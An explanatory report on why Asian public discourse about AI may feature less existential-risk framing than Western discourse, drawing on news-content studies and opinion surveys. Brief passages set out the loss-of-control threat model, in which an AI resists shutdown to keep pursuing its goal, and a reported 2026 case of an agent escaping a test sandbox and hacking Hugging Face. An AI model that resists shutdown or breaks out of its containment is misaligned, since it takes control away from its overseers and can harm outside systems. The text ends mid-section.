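# Why Asian public discourse on AI may feature less existential-risk framing than Western discourse

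## What existential-risk framing is, and what is being compared

Some AI researchers and company leaders warn that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently leave humanity without power over its own future. Western newspapers and politicians have given this warning a good deal of attention since 2023. Commentators often say that people in Asia talk about it much less, and most of these commentators mean China.

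Several versions of the claim appeared within a fortnight in September 2026. The plainest was in The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), where Lily Kuo wrote that for many in China, doomsday warnings feel "remote and distinctly Western". Kuo imagined computer scientists in Silicon Valley losing sleep over an AI that nobody can stop from starting a drone war, while officials in Beijing would "pull the plug", black out the internet and arrest the people responsible. Two weeks earlier, in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, Thorbecke (2026) had cited an essay by China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin. Chen was most concerned about social disorder caused by deepfakes and influence operations, followed by cyberattacks that harvest personal data, and did not mention human extinction.

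On 14 September, however, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) described Chinese policymakers who were already preparing for some of the risks that American researchers were warning about. On 1 October, Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that the prospect of lost jobs and attacks on critical infrastructure was making it harder for China to dismiss the alarm as "a distinctly American obsession". Whether the commentators are right depends largely on which claim they mean.

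### Existential risk and loss of control

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (whether the victims can recover). A stolen car is a personal risk that its owner can endure, a genocide is local and terminal, and a thinning ozone layer is global but endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A future in which people survive under conditions they can never escape would therefore qualify, but a conventional world war, however horrible, would not, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

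Loss of control is a narrower idea: people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it in almost the same words, according to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). Other definitions also require that control be hard or impossible to recover. The 2026 international expert report on AI safety, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), includes only cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise reserves the term for systems with "no clear path to regaining control", and adds that people might cause this deliberately by releasing highly independent systems. A document that carries Singapore's name therefore uses the same concept as the European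 and international ones, which is an early reason to doubt that the idea is foreign to Asia.

Losing control of an AI system need not be an existential catastrophe. If engineers lose control of a system for a weekend and then switch it off, the incident meets the plain definition of loss of control, but humanity's prospects are intact. Even an irreversible loss need not mean extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* allows for irreversible outcomes ranging from dystopia to the "complete marginalization of humanity". This range makes official statements about control hard to interpret. Thorbecke reported that Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that "AI must be kept under human control", which a leader could say out of fear for humanity or for public order.

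The usual account of how a catastrophe would come about has a few steps, which Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) lays out:

1. Developers build a system that can do intellectual work, including AI research, at least as well as people can.
2. They set it to improve itself. Each version helps to build a better one, until the result far exceeds human ability.
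3. The system's goal differs slightly from what its developers wanted. This already happens on a small scale: one agent, trained to collect points in a racing game, learned to drive in circles collecting points and neglected to finish the race.
4. Staying switched on and controlling resources help with almost any goal, so a capable system would tend to pursue both. People who tried to stop it would be in its way, and it would probably win.

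Brookings accepts that this problem is real but argues that policymakers should spend most of their effort on more urgent harms. Harsher critics doubt the reasoning itself. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found bold claims that often lacked support. This disagreement matters when comparing regions, because writers who don't mention existential risk may have considered the argument and found it weak, or they may never have encountered it.

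### One event, told three ways

Framing is the choice of what a story is chiefly about. Existential-risk framing presents AI chiefly as a possible cause of extinction or permanent disempowerment, rather than as a matter of jobs, privacy, fraud or growth. The best-known example is a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of prominent people and published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an organisation in San Francisco. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war, and mentioned no other worry about AI. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament, as Bareis and colleagues recount.

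News stories are rarely so pure. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that one of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Writers agreed on those basic facts but told quite different stories.

Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, treated the break-in as a security failure. The agent had escaped the confinement that separates tests from the open internet, and Cameron linked the breach to concern about new models' growing hacking ability. A reader of that story would want stronger barriers. Hawkins (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Launched An 'Unprecedented' Hack On Rival AI System*, told a business story in which one company's product had attacked a rival and the company had not noticed at first. A reader of that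 version would ask about competence and liability.

The extinction framing came later, in Thorbecke's October column. She treated the break-in as the start of a "safety reckoning" and cited it alongside a warning from a researcher who had quit Anthropic, another American AI developer, that the people building the technology believe it could "kill us all" within a decade. In this framing, the break-in is an early example of a danger that might one day be fatal.

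Small choices of wording account for much of this framing. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an unsigned website, says that 700 agents joined the attack, three "considered warning humans" and none did. Those verbs make the software sound like a group of conspirators. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward describes the agent's behavior much more plainly: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He thought the agent had cheated, not gone rogue.

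A comparison of regions has to examine how each story treats its subject, because keyword searches will overcount existential-risk framing in some cases and miss relevant discussion in others. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, translated a report from the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* about three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. A search would reasonably count the report as existential-risk coverage, although its headline attributes the "Doomsday Warning" to an American. Searches can also miss discussion that uses different terms. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has argued, in Thorbecke's summary, that Westerners underrate Chinese progress towards self-improving AI partly because Chinese researchers describe it differently.

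### Three claims that people run together

Public discourse is what people say openly in news, social media, books, speeches and debate, while public opinion is what they report believing or feeling in surveys. The two differ partly because of salience, which is how readily a subject comes up without prompting. Someone may agree when a pollster asks whether AI could end humanity, but never raise the subject themselves. The contrast between Asia and the West could therefore mean that Asian media mention existential risk less often, that Asian publics believe in it less, or that Asian publics are more optimistic about AI in general.

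Four imaginary countries, with made-up figures, show how these come apart. Country A stands in for the West.

| Country | AI news stories that mention extinction | Adults who think AI could cause extinction | Adults who expect AI to do more good than harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 35% |
| B | 2% | 40% | 35% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| D | 10% | 40% | 70% |

Editors in Country B rarely cover existential risk from AI, perhaps because they find it far-fetched or because the authorities discourage it, yet their readers hold the same beliefs as readers in Country A, having picked them up from films or foreign websites. In Country C, newspapers carry many warnings, but the public is unconcerned. People in Country D fear extinction as much as people in A do, but are twice as optimistic about AI. They can hold both views because a person can think AI will most likely improve hospitals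 and schools and still see some chance that it ends in disaster.

Much of the evidence offered on this question in 2026 concerns general optimism about AI. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) cites a survey in which 69 percent of Chinese people thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, and credits everyday usefulness, legal safeguards and a society used to rapid change. Wei (2026), in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?*, attributes the difference to job prospects. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reported for Gallup that optimism outweighs concern across 37 countries and that worry runs high in Western ones. Gallup calls this pattern the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). None of these findings is about extinction,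 so they don't show that Asians dismiss existential risk.

### Which Asia, and which West

"Asia" in this comparison means China, India, Japan, South Korea and the countries of Southeast Asia. "The West" means the United States, Canada, Britain, the European Union, Australia and New Zealand.

China is a poor stand-in for the rest of Asia. It builds advanced AI models in open rivalry with the United States, and its government supervises the press. Japan and South Korea are rich democracies and American allies. India has more people than China, competitive elections and a large English-language press. If Chinese writers distrust American warnings because they suspect a plan to hold China back, that reason does not apply in Japan. Confident claims about China are also often poorly supported. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes repeatedly meeting people around the AI industry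 who began "I'm not a China expert, but…" and then defended an American strategy that depended on what China would do. Thompson spent two weeks asking a dozen specialists about China.

English-speaking countries don't represent the West well either. The pollster Mandate surveyed nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries. According to Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (2026), 50 percent of Americans and 46 percent of Britons said AI was already harming society, compared with 35 percent in continental Europe. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, more than four in ten were neutral or did not know. The survey measured general attitudes, not belief in extinction. Still, researchers who compared China with the United States alone could mistake something peculiar to Americans for a gap between Asia and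 the West.

### Four tests for an explanation

Plenty of causes could sound plausible for a gap like this one, and most of them come with a ready anecdote. A proposed explanation has to pass four tests:

1. The regions really differ in the proposed cause.
2. The cause affects people's attitudes to AI.
3. Those attitudes affect existential-risk framing in particular, and not only general optimism or worry.
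4. The explanation fits within-region variation, meaning the differences among Asian countries and among Western ones.

Distance from the leading edge of AI development is a useful explanation to test because it has been offered for both China and continental Europe. Thorbecke reported that Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that American firms were debating. Social Europe gives a similar reason for the calmer mood in continental Europe, which is not leading the race either.

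According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 64.5 percent of the notable AI models developed in 2024 came from the United States and 24.2 percent from China. Whether distance from the leading edge of AI development keeps people calm is less certain. Mandate's survey figures fit this idea, but Americans differ from continental Europeans in many other ways, including much stronger opposition to data centres near their homes. The survey also doesn't measure existential-risk framing, since a person who thinks AI already harms society may have deepfakes in mind. The hardest test is within Asia. If the idea is right, existential risk should come up more in China than in Japan or Indonesia, where developers build far fewer notable models.

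## How often news coverage in each region raises existential risk

North American newspapers draw more cautionary lessons about AI than English-language papers in China and India do. Evidence on existential risk is more limited and more mixed. The study behind this finding on caution didn't count stories about extinction, and a broad comparison that did found a smaller share in North America than in Europe or the Middle East. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), which reviews earlier research on how people talk about AI, calls the body of large-scale work "relatively small".

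### The moral of a news story

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared the lessons that newspapers in four regions draw from stories about AI. They searched twelve English-language outlets and found 48,201 articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 that mentioned AI. Many were irrelevant (“AI” can also mean Air India, for example), so they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, name three central topics for each article and kept only the articles with AI among the three. On 100 articles that the researchers had labelled by hand, this filter scored 0.85 out of 1. It left 8,924 AI stories. The study's headline total of 12,924 also includes 4,000 of the rejected articles, 1,000 from each region, which served as a comparison group.

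Two models, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, then wrote the moral of each story in one sentence and reduced it to one to three keywords. For a story about police arresting the wrong man because of a faulty facial-recognition match, a model might write that authorities should check a machine's output, and choose the keywords "accountability" and "justice". Both are on the study's list of 13 caution keywords, which also includes "privacy", "risk", "safety" and "trust". A second list, for innovation, has words such as "growth" and "efficiency", and a story can match both lists or neither.

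The table shows the number of AI stories, out of 100, in which each model would find at least one caution keyword. These counts are calculated from the paper's regression results for one wording of the question.

| Region | Outlets | AI stories | Cautionary per 100, Gemini | Cautionary per 100, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | Wall Street Journal, New York Times, Washington Post, Globe and Mail | 2,832 | 65 | 48 |
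| Middle East | The National, Gulf News, Al Jazeera English | 1,239 | 54 | 37 |
| India | Times of India, Hindustan Times, The Hindu | 3,167 | 49 | 32 |
| China | South China Morning Post, China Daily | 1,686 | 46 | 29 |

On average, 15 more stories per 100 had a cautionary moral in North America than elsewhere. That count changed by about 17 depending on the model used, so the count in any one cell means little. In a sample of 100 stories, human raters judged 96 percent of GPT-4o's keywords and 82 percent of Gemini's to be at least moderately relevant, but the two models' lists of most frequent keywords overlapped only modestly.

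A cautionary moral is much broader than existential-risk framing. No word on the list refers to extinction or to losing control of AI. A column warning that AI will kill everyone would probably be labelled "caution" or "responsibility", and would count the same as the wrongful arrest. The words that most set North American stories apart were "skepticism", "risk", "exploitation", "greed" and "bias", and several of those sound like complaints about companies. *Disappointment or hype?*, a content analysis of three leading American dailies, also found a cautious tone, but the coverage focused more on everyday uses and current effects than on speculative futures.

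### Gloomy about AI, or gloomy in general

North American newspapers may also be more cautious about AI because their coverage is more negative in general. Piper and Pearman had the models label each story's tone, and estimated that 33 percent of North American AI stories were negative, against 13 to 15 percent in the other regions. Among the comparison stories, which were not mainly about AI, the figure was 41 percent in North America and 15 to 25 percent elsewhere. When they compared stories of similar tone, the difference in cautionary morals shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. They concluded that a general habit of negative reporting explains most of the difference.

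That conclusion is less secure than the drop from 15 to 5 suggests. The researchers' published question for measuring tone is whether the story represents *AI* positively, negatively or neutrally. A story that represents AI negatively will usually have a cautionary moral too, so adjusting for tone may remove real concern about AI along with general negativity.

Once tone is taken into account, Middle Eastern outlets were no less cautious than North American ones, but Indian and Chinese outlets were still less cautious. The odds of a story having a cautionary moral were about a fifth lower in India and a third lower in China. Outlets in the China group were much less negative in their AI stories than in their other stories, while in India the two kinds of story had about the same tone. A more cheerful tone across all topics might therefore explain much of the Indian pattern, but the Chinese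 one seems to involve AI in particular.

### Counting the harms that stories report

Sorting stories by the kind of harm they describe measures existential-risk coverage more directly. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) did this for the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Six months earlier, in January 2025, the same researchers published a wider comparison of 27 countries in six regions, with existential risk as one of six categories. Existential risk ranked fifth overall, behind societal, legal, content-safety and cognitive risks and ahead of environmental risk. Its share was 6.7 percent in North America and 9.0 percent in both Europe and the Middle East.

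European news stories raise existential risk more often than North American ones, by about two stories in 100. This counts against the view that existential risk is an American obsession, and it shows that news coverage varies within the West.

The follow-up study has more detailed figures for an Asian country, India. The researchers used GDELT, a database that tracks online news, to find English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that matched any of 40 search terms. After removing press-release sites and news aggregators, they had 178,172 links, but they could download only 31,252 of the articles because the rest were no longer online or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages. GPT-4o picked out the stories that described an effect of AI, summarised each harm in a sentence, and assigned each sentence to one of seven categories from a catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT.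 The researchers checked a sample by hand at each stage. On the same scale as before, the model scored 0.82 at picking out relevant stories and 0.90 at assigning categories, and its summaries were right for 48 of 50 articles.

Each category's share is the percentage of stories that report at least one harm in that category. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one story can report harms in several categories. The average story in the sample reported three harms, each assigned to a single category. An article about a company that replaced its staff with a chatbot, which then leaked customers' data, would count once under socioeconomic harm and once under privacy. The American shares add up to 152 percent, so the typical American story covered one or two categories.

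These percentages can also mislead because they are shares of only the stories that report some harm, which are more common in the United States. Based on the story totals in the January comparison, about 43% of American AI stories reported a harm, compared with 25% of Indian ones. The next table gives shares of all AI stories, which is closer to what a newspaper reader would see.

| Per 100 AI stories | United States | India |
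|---|---|---|
| Report any harm | 43 | 25 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 16 | 7 |
| Malicious use | 14 | 9 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 9 | 4 |
| AI system safety and failures | 9 | 4 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 4 |
| Privacy and security | 6 | 4 |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 4 | 2 |

The category closest to existential risk is AI system safety and failures, which appeared in about nine out of 100 American stories and about four out of 100 Indian ones. American papers also carried roughly twice as many stories about job losses and discrimination. The figures for India therefore fit a press that reports fewer harms of every kind, and they don't suggest that Indian editors avoid stories about runaway machines in particular. In India, there may be no gap specific to existential risk to explain.

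Even nine in 100 overstates how often American readers encountered existential risk. The system-safety category includes AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes, but also AI that is unreliable or hard to understand, such as a driverless car confused by fog. The January comparison, which counts existential risk separately, suggests a lower number. If its 6.7 percent is also a share of the stories that report harms, existential risk appeared in about three of every 100 AI stories in North America.

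The content of these stories also depends on the outlet. Allaham and colleagues split the American outlets by political leaning and found that system-safety stories in right-leaning outlets warned about extinction and loss of control over civilisation, while left-leaning outlets wrote more about weak guardrails and chatbots without a moral compass. Two newspapers could therefore have the same score but be covering quite different concerns.

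### Korean news, and one reader who thought of *The Terminator*

The best large study in an Asian language is South Korean: *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk* (Kim and Jung, 2025). Kim and Jung collected 56,468 Korean-language articles containing the phrase "generative AI", which 115 outlets published on the web portal Naver between January 2023 and June 2024. They also collected the ten most-liked reader comments under each article, 68,393 in total. They then used software to group sentences with similar meanings into topics.

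Business topics were the most prominent in the news, including how companies were adopting AI, the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, company profits and stock investment. Readers' comments included discussion of short selling, smartphones and the regulation of games. These topics reflect a country that makes chips and owns shares in chipmakers, and they fit the idea that Asian coverage treats AI as an industry. However, the six largest news topics together covered only about 12 percent of the sentences, so the rest could have included substantial discussion of existential risk.

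Kim and Jung then scored how closely each topic matched 22 risks from earlier research, where 1 is a perfect match and anything below 0.5 is a weak one. Cybersecurity scored highest for news articles (0.576) and misuse for comments (0.507). Extinction was not one of the 22 risks, so it could not be ranked. The closest risk was "governance", which ranked fourth for news and third for comments. Its definition covers problems of human control over AI, but also data fragmentation and public trust. Some of the governance score may reflect worry about losing control, but the scores don't distinguish that from complaints about incompatible software.

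The method can miss existential fears. One reader's comment called ChatGPT "a human-made disaster", mentioned *The Terminator* and described a terrible world where machines keep people as servants. This clearly expresses a fear of permanent disempowerment, but the software assigned the comment to "cryptocurrencies and damages", a topic whose keywords included "disaster" and "fraud". A list of leading topics is therefore poor evidence that this fear is absent in South Korea, although one comment doesn't show how common it is.

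Coverage also varies within South Korea. Dolan (2025) reported in *Media coverage of artificial intelligence split along political lines, study finds* that conservative newspapers there tend to stress the benefits and advances of AI more than progressive ones do. A study that sampled only one of these groups would misrepresent the country's coverage.

*A Critical Metaphor Analysis of the Representations of AI in Online News* (Zhang, 2025) examines metaphors for AI in mainland Chinese news articles and links them to Chinese philosophy and political ideology. It helps show how Chinese journalists describe AI, but it doesn't measure the share of stories that mention extinction. Comparable counts for Japanese, Hindi or Indonesian news are missing too. News coverage therefore hasn't been used to test the prediction that existential risk should come up more in China than in Japan or Indonesia because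 China is nearer the leading edge of AI development.

### Whose newspapers stand for a region

Most of the comparisons use English-language papers because the researchers and their software could read them. This sample covers the mainstream press in the United States, but in China it covers papers that most people don't read, and in India it leaves out newspapers in Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and other languages. It is hard to tell how this affects the results. English-language papers in Asia have internationally minded readers and may carry more of the American debate than local papers do, in which case the true gap would be wider. But they may also be the papers most concerned with investors and the national image, and so may play down existential risk, in which case the true gap would be narrower.

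About 42 percent of Piper and Pearman's Chinese AI stories came from China Daily, and the other 58 percent came from the South China Morning Post, which is published in Hong Kong. China Media Project (2025) describes China Daily as the Chinese government's flagship English-language newspaper, and Lingua Sinica (2026) describes the Communist Party's demand that journalism emphasise positives and suppress critical coverage. A low level of caution in China Daily may therefore reflect its instructions more than its journalists' views, let alone its readers'. Piper and Pearman repeated their analysis with each newspaper left out in turn, and the North American difference stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points after adjusting for tone. This is reassuring about the overall result but less so about China, because more than half of the stories from outside North America were Indian.

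These studies include little news from Southeast Asia. Allaham and colleagues counted CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, among the American outlets, where its 123 stories were too few to noticeably affect the group's results. *News Coverage of Artificial Intelligence in Online News* compares CNA with CNN and Al Jazeera English, but it uses only 15 stories from CNA, 19 from CNN and 10 from Al Jazeera. One more CNA story about extinction would raise CNA's share of such stories by almost seven percentage points, which is as large as the North American figure for existential risk.

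Freie Universität Berlin's *Neue Publikation* (2026) summarises a study by Bárbara Mota of 6,829 articles published between 2010 and 2024 in twelve newspapers, six from the Global North and six from the Global South. Mota found that the two groups portray AI in fundamentally different ways, and that coverage in the South expresses the greatest hopes for it, especially as a way to catch up. This fits the Indian results well. But a division by wealth would group Japan and South Korea with Europe and the United States, so it can't substitute for a comparison of Asia with the West.

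Syndication also probably makes Asian coverage look more like Western coverage than it would if local reporters had written all of it. When an Indian newspaper prints a Reuters report about an American scientist who fears extinction, the story counts as Indian coverage, though a newsroom in another country decided to write it. Few American papers reprint Indian reports about AI. Removing press-release sites, as Allaham and colleagues did, doesn't remove agency stories from a newspaper's own website.

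Social media is the largest omission from these studies, and perhaps the most important one for younger readers. The Korean comments are the only material from ordinary users, and Kim and Jung point out that people who comment on news articles respond to an agenda journalists have already set. Alarming content may also spread further online than in print. Kim and Jung cite an analysis of 501 of the most-viewed YouTube videos about AI, which found that users were more likely to watch and comment on those that stressed its threat to society. Comparable counts from Weibo, WeChat or Japanese users of X could considerably change how the regions compare.

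### Coverage before 2025, and since

Concern about losing control of AI appeared in the American press well before these studies began. *Method, Mind, and Morality* recounts Fast and Horvitz's analysis of 30 years of New York Times coverage, which found this concern growing alongside hopes for healthcare. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in one newspaper each from the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil. The study found the reporting more nuanced and critical than the usual picture of journalists hyping AI. Horvathova's 2024 dissertation closely reads a selection of British news articles to examine how they portrayed AI as an existential risk, so it does not show how common that portrayal is.

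Data on more recent coverage are scarce. The main comparisons stop in September or October 2024, and the Korean one in June of that year. Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* describes an analysis by the media-monitoring firm Carma of 12,000 articles published in 37 markets throughout 2025. Carma found that 57 percent of the coverage was positive and that chief executives were the most visible and most consistently upbeat commentators. These figures measure tone, so they can't be compared with the earlier figures on existential risk. They also predate the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and the warnings that followed it. If those events made Asian newspapers write more about losing control of AI, as some commentary from September 2026 suggests, the studies of coverage from 2022 to 2024 would not show it.

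## What surveys in Asia and the West show about belief and worry

People in most Asian countries are much more positive about AI than people in most Western countries. The evidence that they worry less about its dangers is much weaker. Outside China, there is little sign that fewer of them believe AI could escape human control or end humanity.

Pollsters have asked how people feel about AI in general, how serious they think its dangers are, and whether they expect extinction or loss of control.

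### Excitement and nervousness

The market-research company Ipsos surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries for its AI Monitor 2026. It measured excitement and nervousness about AI separately, so one person could report both. Ipsos' *AI in Asia* (2026) stresses how much Asian countries differ from one another. The last column of the table shows the excited share minus the nervous share.

| Country | Excited | Nervous | Difference |
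|---|---|---|---|
| China | 83% | 40% | +43 |
| India | 79% | 63% | +16 |
| Thailand | 77% | 61% | +16 |
| Malaysia | 71% | 53% | +18 |
| Singapore | 61% | 58% | +3 |
| Japan | 47% | 31% | +16 |
| New Zealand | 40% | 65% | −25 |
| Germany | 37% | 41% | −4 |
| Australia | 36% | 67% | −31 |
| United States | 33% | 64% | −31 |

People in every Asian country in the table are more excited about AI than people in any Western one. Levels of nervousness overlap between the regions, with Indians about as nervous as Americans and Germans about as nervous as the Chinese.

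Some people agree with whatever a pollster puts to them, which raises both the excited and the nervous figures. The last column roughly cancels this out by subtracting the nervous figure from the excited one to give a balance. Japan and India have the same balance, even though Japan looks less enthusiastic in the first column. The balance is positive in all six Asian countries and negative in all four Western ones, so the gap in optimism is probably real.

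Answers about jobs have a similar pattern. In Ipsos' *Predictions 2025 Report* (2024), 64 percent of Chinese respondents and 61 percent of Americans thought AI would probably destroy many jobs in their country in the coming year. But 77 percent of Chinese respondents thought it would create many jobs, compared with 36 percent of Americans.

People who are excited about AI can also have a specific fear about it, such as its effect on jobs. In South Korea, Ipsos found that 74 percent of people were excited about AI, but 55 percent thought it would make the job market worse and only 14 percent thought it would make it better. Some of that excitement may be a fear of being left behind.

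Asian publics look less enthusiastic when people have to weigh excitement against concern. For *How People Around the World View AI*, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries in 2025 whether they were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, more concerned than excited, or equally both. No more than 30 percent were mainly excited in any country. Only 16 percent of South Koreans were mainly concerned, the lowest share in the survey, compared with about half of adults in the United States, Italy and Australia. More than half of South Koreans must therefore have felt both equally or given no answer. Pew didn't survey China.

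A survey by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne found that only 35 percent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, about half the share in China.

Opinion on AI also varies within the West. In August 2025 the polling company YouGov surveyed nine Western countries and found that 49 percent of Spaniards and 42 percent of Danes expected AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks. In Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, only 25 to 28 percent did. Mandate's survey found a similar split between English speakers and continental Europeans. A comparison of China with the United States therefore sets one of the most optimistic Asian countries against one of the most pessimistic Western ones.

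Part of the gap is also recent. Public First, a London consultancy, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, American feeling about AI fell from strongly positive to barely positive in two years. Among Britons aged 18 to 24, net positive feeling fell from 62 percent in 2023 to 46 percent in 2026. Asian countries in the poll stayed far more optimistic. Old religious or philosophical traditions might help explain Asian optimism, but they can't explain why Americans became gloomier so quickly.

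### How serious the dangers seem

Worry about AI's dangers is less strongly linked to region. In July and August 2025, the research consultancy GlobeScan surveyed 31,960 people online in 33 markets. It asked them to rate possible global problems, including "the dangers of artificial intelligence", on a scale from very serious to not at all serious. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* reports the share of Generation Z, the youngest adults, who chose "very serious".

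| Asian markets | Very serious | Western markets | Very serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 40% | United States | 40% |
| Indonesia | 39% | Australia | 34% |
| Singapore | 30% | Britain | 30% |
| South Korea | 21% | Germany | 24% |
| China | 13% | France | 18% |
| Thailand | 12% | Netherlands | 16% |
| Japan | 12% | Italy | 13% |

Asian and Western markets differ little on average in GlobeScan's survey. The simple average is 23 percent for the nine Asian markets, including Vietnam and Hong Kong, and 24 percent for the twelve Western ones. Differences within each region are far larger. GlobeScan's headline contrasts anxious young Americans with calm young Chinese, but comparing India with the Netherlands in the same data would suggest the opposite regional pattern.

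Indian adults are among the most excited about AI in Ipsos' survey, but in GlobeScan's, young Indians are as likely as young Americans to call AI's dangers very serious. Anyone who argues that Indians seldom discuss existential risk because they feel relaxed about AI would have to explain this worry.

These figures don't show which dangers people had in mind. A graduate in Mumbai may have thought about entry-level jobs, and a student in Sydney about deepfakes. GlobeScan connects young people's answers to their job prospects. The published figures also leave out everyone who said "somewhat serious", so a country where people avoid the strongest option on a scale will look less worried than it is.

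That may be why some countries' results seem to differ so much from one survey to the next. In Thailand, 61 percent of adults told Ipsos that AI made them nervous, but only 12 percent of young Thais called its dangers very serious. Young Italians were about as calm as young Chinese people, yet around half of Italian adults told Pew they were mainly concerned. Age may account for some of this, but describing either country from a single question would be unwise.

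### Extinction as a priority and as a prediction

In October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, a British government body commissioned interviews with about 1,100 adults in each of nine countries, three Asian (Japan, Singapore and South Korea) and six Western. The interviewers asked whether people agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This is nearly the sentence that the Center for AI Safety had published that May, and no other survey comes closer to it.

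The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* reports that agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority was highest in South Korea, at 56 percent, and lowest in Germany, at 40 percent. Japan and Singapore fell in between.

Respondents could agree with that statement without expecting the event, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Many may also have had no firm view. No more than 13 percent disagreed in any country, so at least 47 percent of Germans neither agreed nor disagreed.

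In this survey, more South Koreans thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks than thought the reverse, and they were also the most likely to call reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Like the people of the imaginary Country D, they are hopeful about AI but still take the worst case seriously. In Japan, as in the United States, Britain, Canada, France and Germany, more people thought that the risks outweighed the benefits than the reverse. In nearly all nine countries, more than half of respondents were worried about humans losing control of AI.

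Western newspapers may report the warning that AI could cause human extinction more often than Asian ones do, but few people in the West rank AI among the top threats to humanity. YouGov asked people in the nine countries it surveyed to choose the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Depending on the country, 9 to 16 percent chose robots or AI, while 53 to 65 percent chose nuclear war.

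### What elite Chinese students think

The most detailed evidence on views of existential risk in China comes from students. In April 2024, two researchers affiliated with Peking University surveyed 518 students there and 510 at Tsinghua University. These are China's two most prestigious universities, and many of their graduates go on to influential jobs. The researchers recruited students through online forums open only to current students and paid each a randomly chosen sum of up to 20 yuan (less than three dollars).

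Eighty percent of the students agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7 percent disagreed. When they ranked possible causes of human extinction by likelihood, they put misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's) last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. American adults also ranked AI last when the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question, so this ranking is not unique to the Chinese students.

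The students did differ from Americans on a direct question about extinction. Only 17 percent of the students agreed that AI could threaten the existence of the human race, while 64 percent disagreed and 19 percent were neutral or unsure. The question was a close translation of one from an earlier YouGov poll of 1,000 American adults, in which 17 percent called extinction caused by AI very likely and another 27 percent called it somewhat likely. On these figures, Americans were more than twice as likely as the students to take the possibility seriously.

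The best evidence that belief in existential risk is lower in China is probably a comparison of students at two elite universities, Tsinghua and Peking University, with ordinary American adults. Education could therefore explain part of the gap. Tsinghua is the more scientific university, and its students were less likely than Peking University's to think that AI would eventually surpass human intelligence. If technical training makes people more sceptical, students at MIT might also give lower answers than the American public. American answers also vary with the wording of the question. Rethink Priorities got lower estimates when it asked about extinction within 10 or 50 years.

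The students had not dismissed existential risk, either. Asked to choose the most worrying risk from AI, 27 percent chose surveillance, and existential risk came second, ahead of misinformation and inequality. A student may think extinction unlikely and still find it more disturbing than biased hiring software. Thirty-five percent supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, while 43 percent opposed one. About 60 percent of Americans had supported a pause in polls a year earlier, soon after a well-publicised open letter called for one.

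### Rogue AI, asteroids and the habit of agreeing

Ipsos has asked the public about loss of control in far more countries. In its end-of-year surveys, it asked how likely it was that "a rogue artificial intelligence program that can't be shut down" would cause significant havoc around the world in the following year. The question doesn't mention extinction, and respondents might imagine anything from a machine takeover to a week of disruption at airlines and banks. Ipsos compared the scenario with the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, when a faulty software update caused computer outages around the world.

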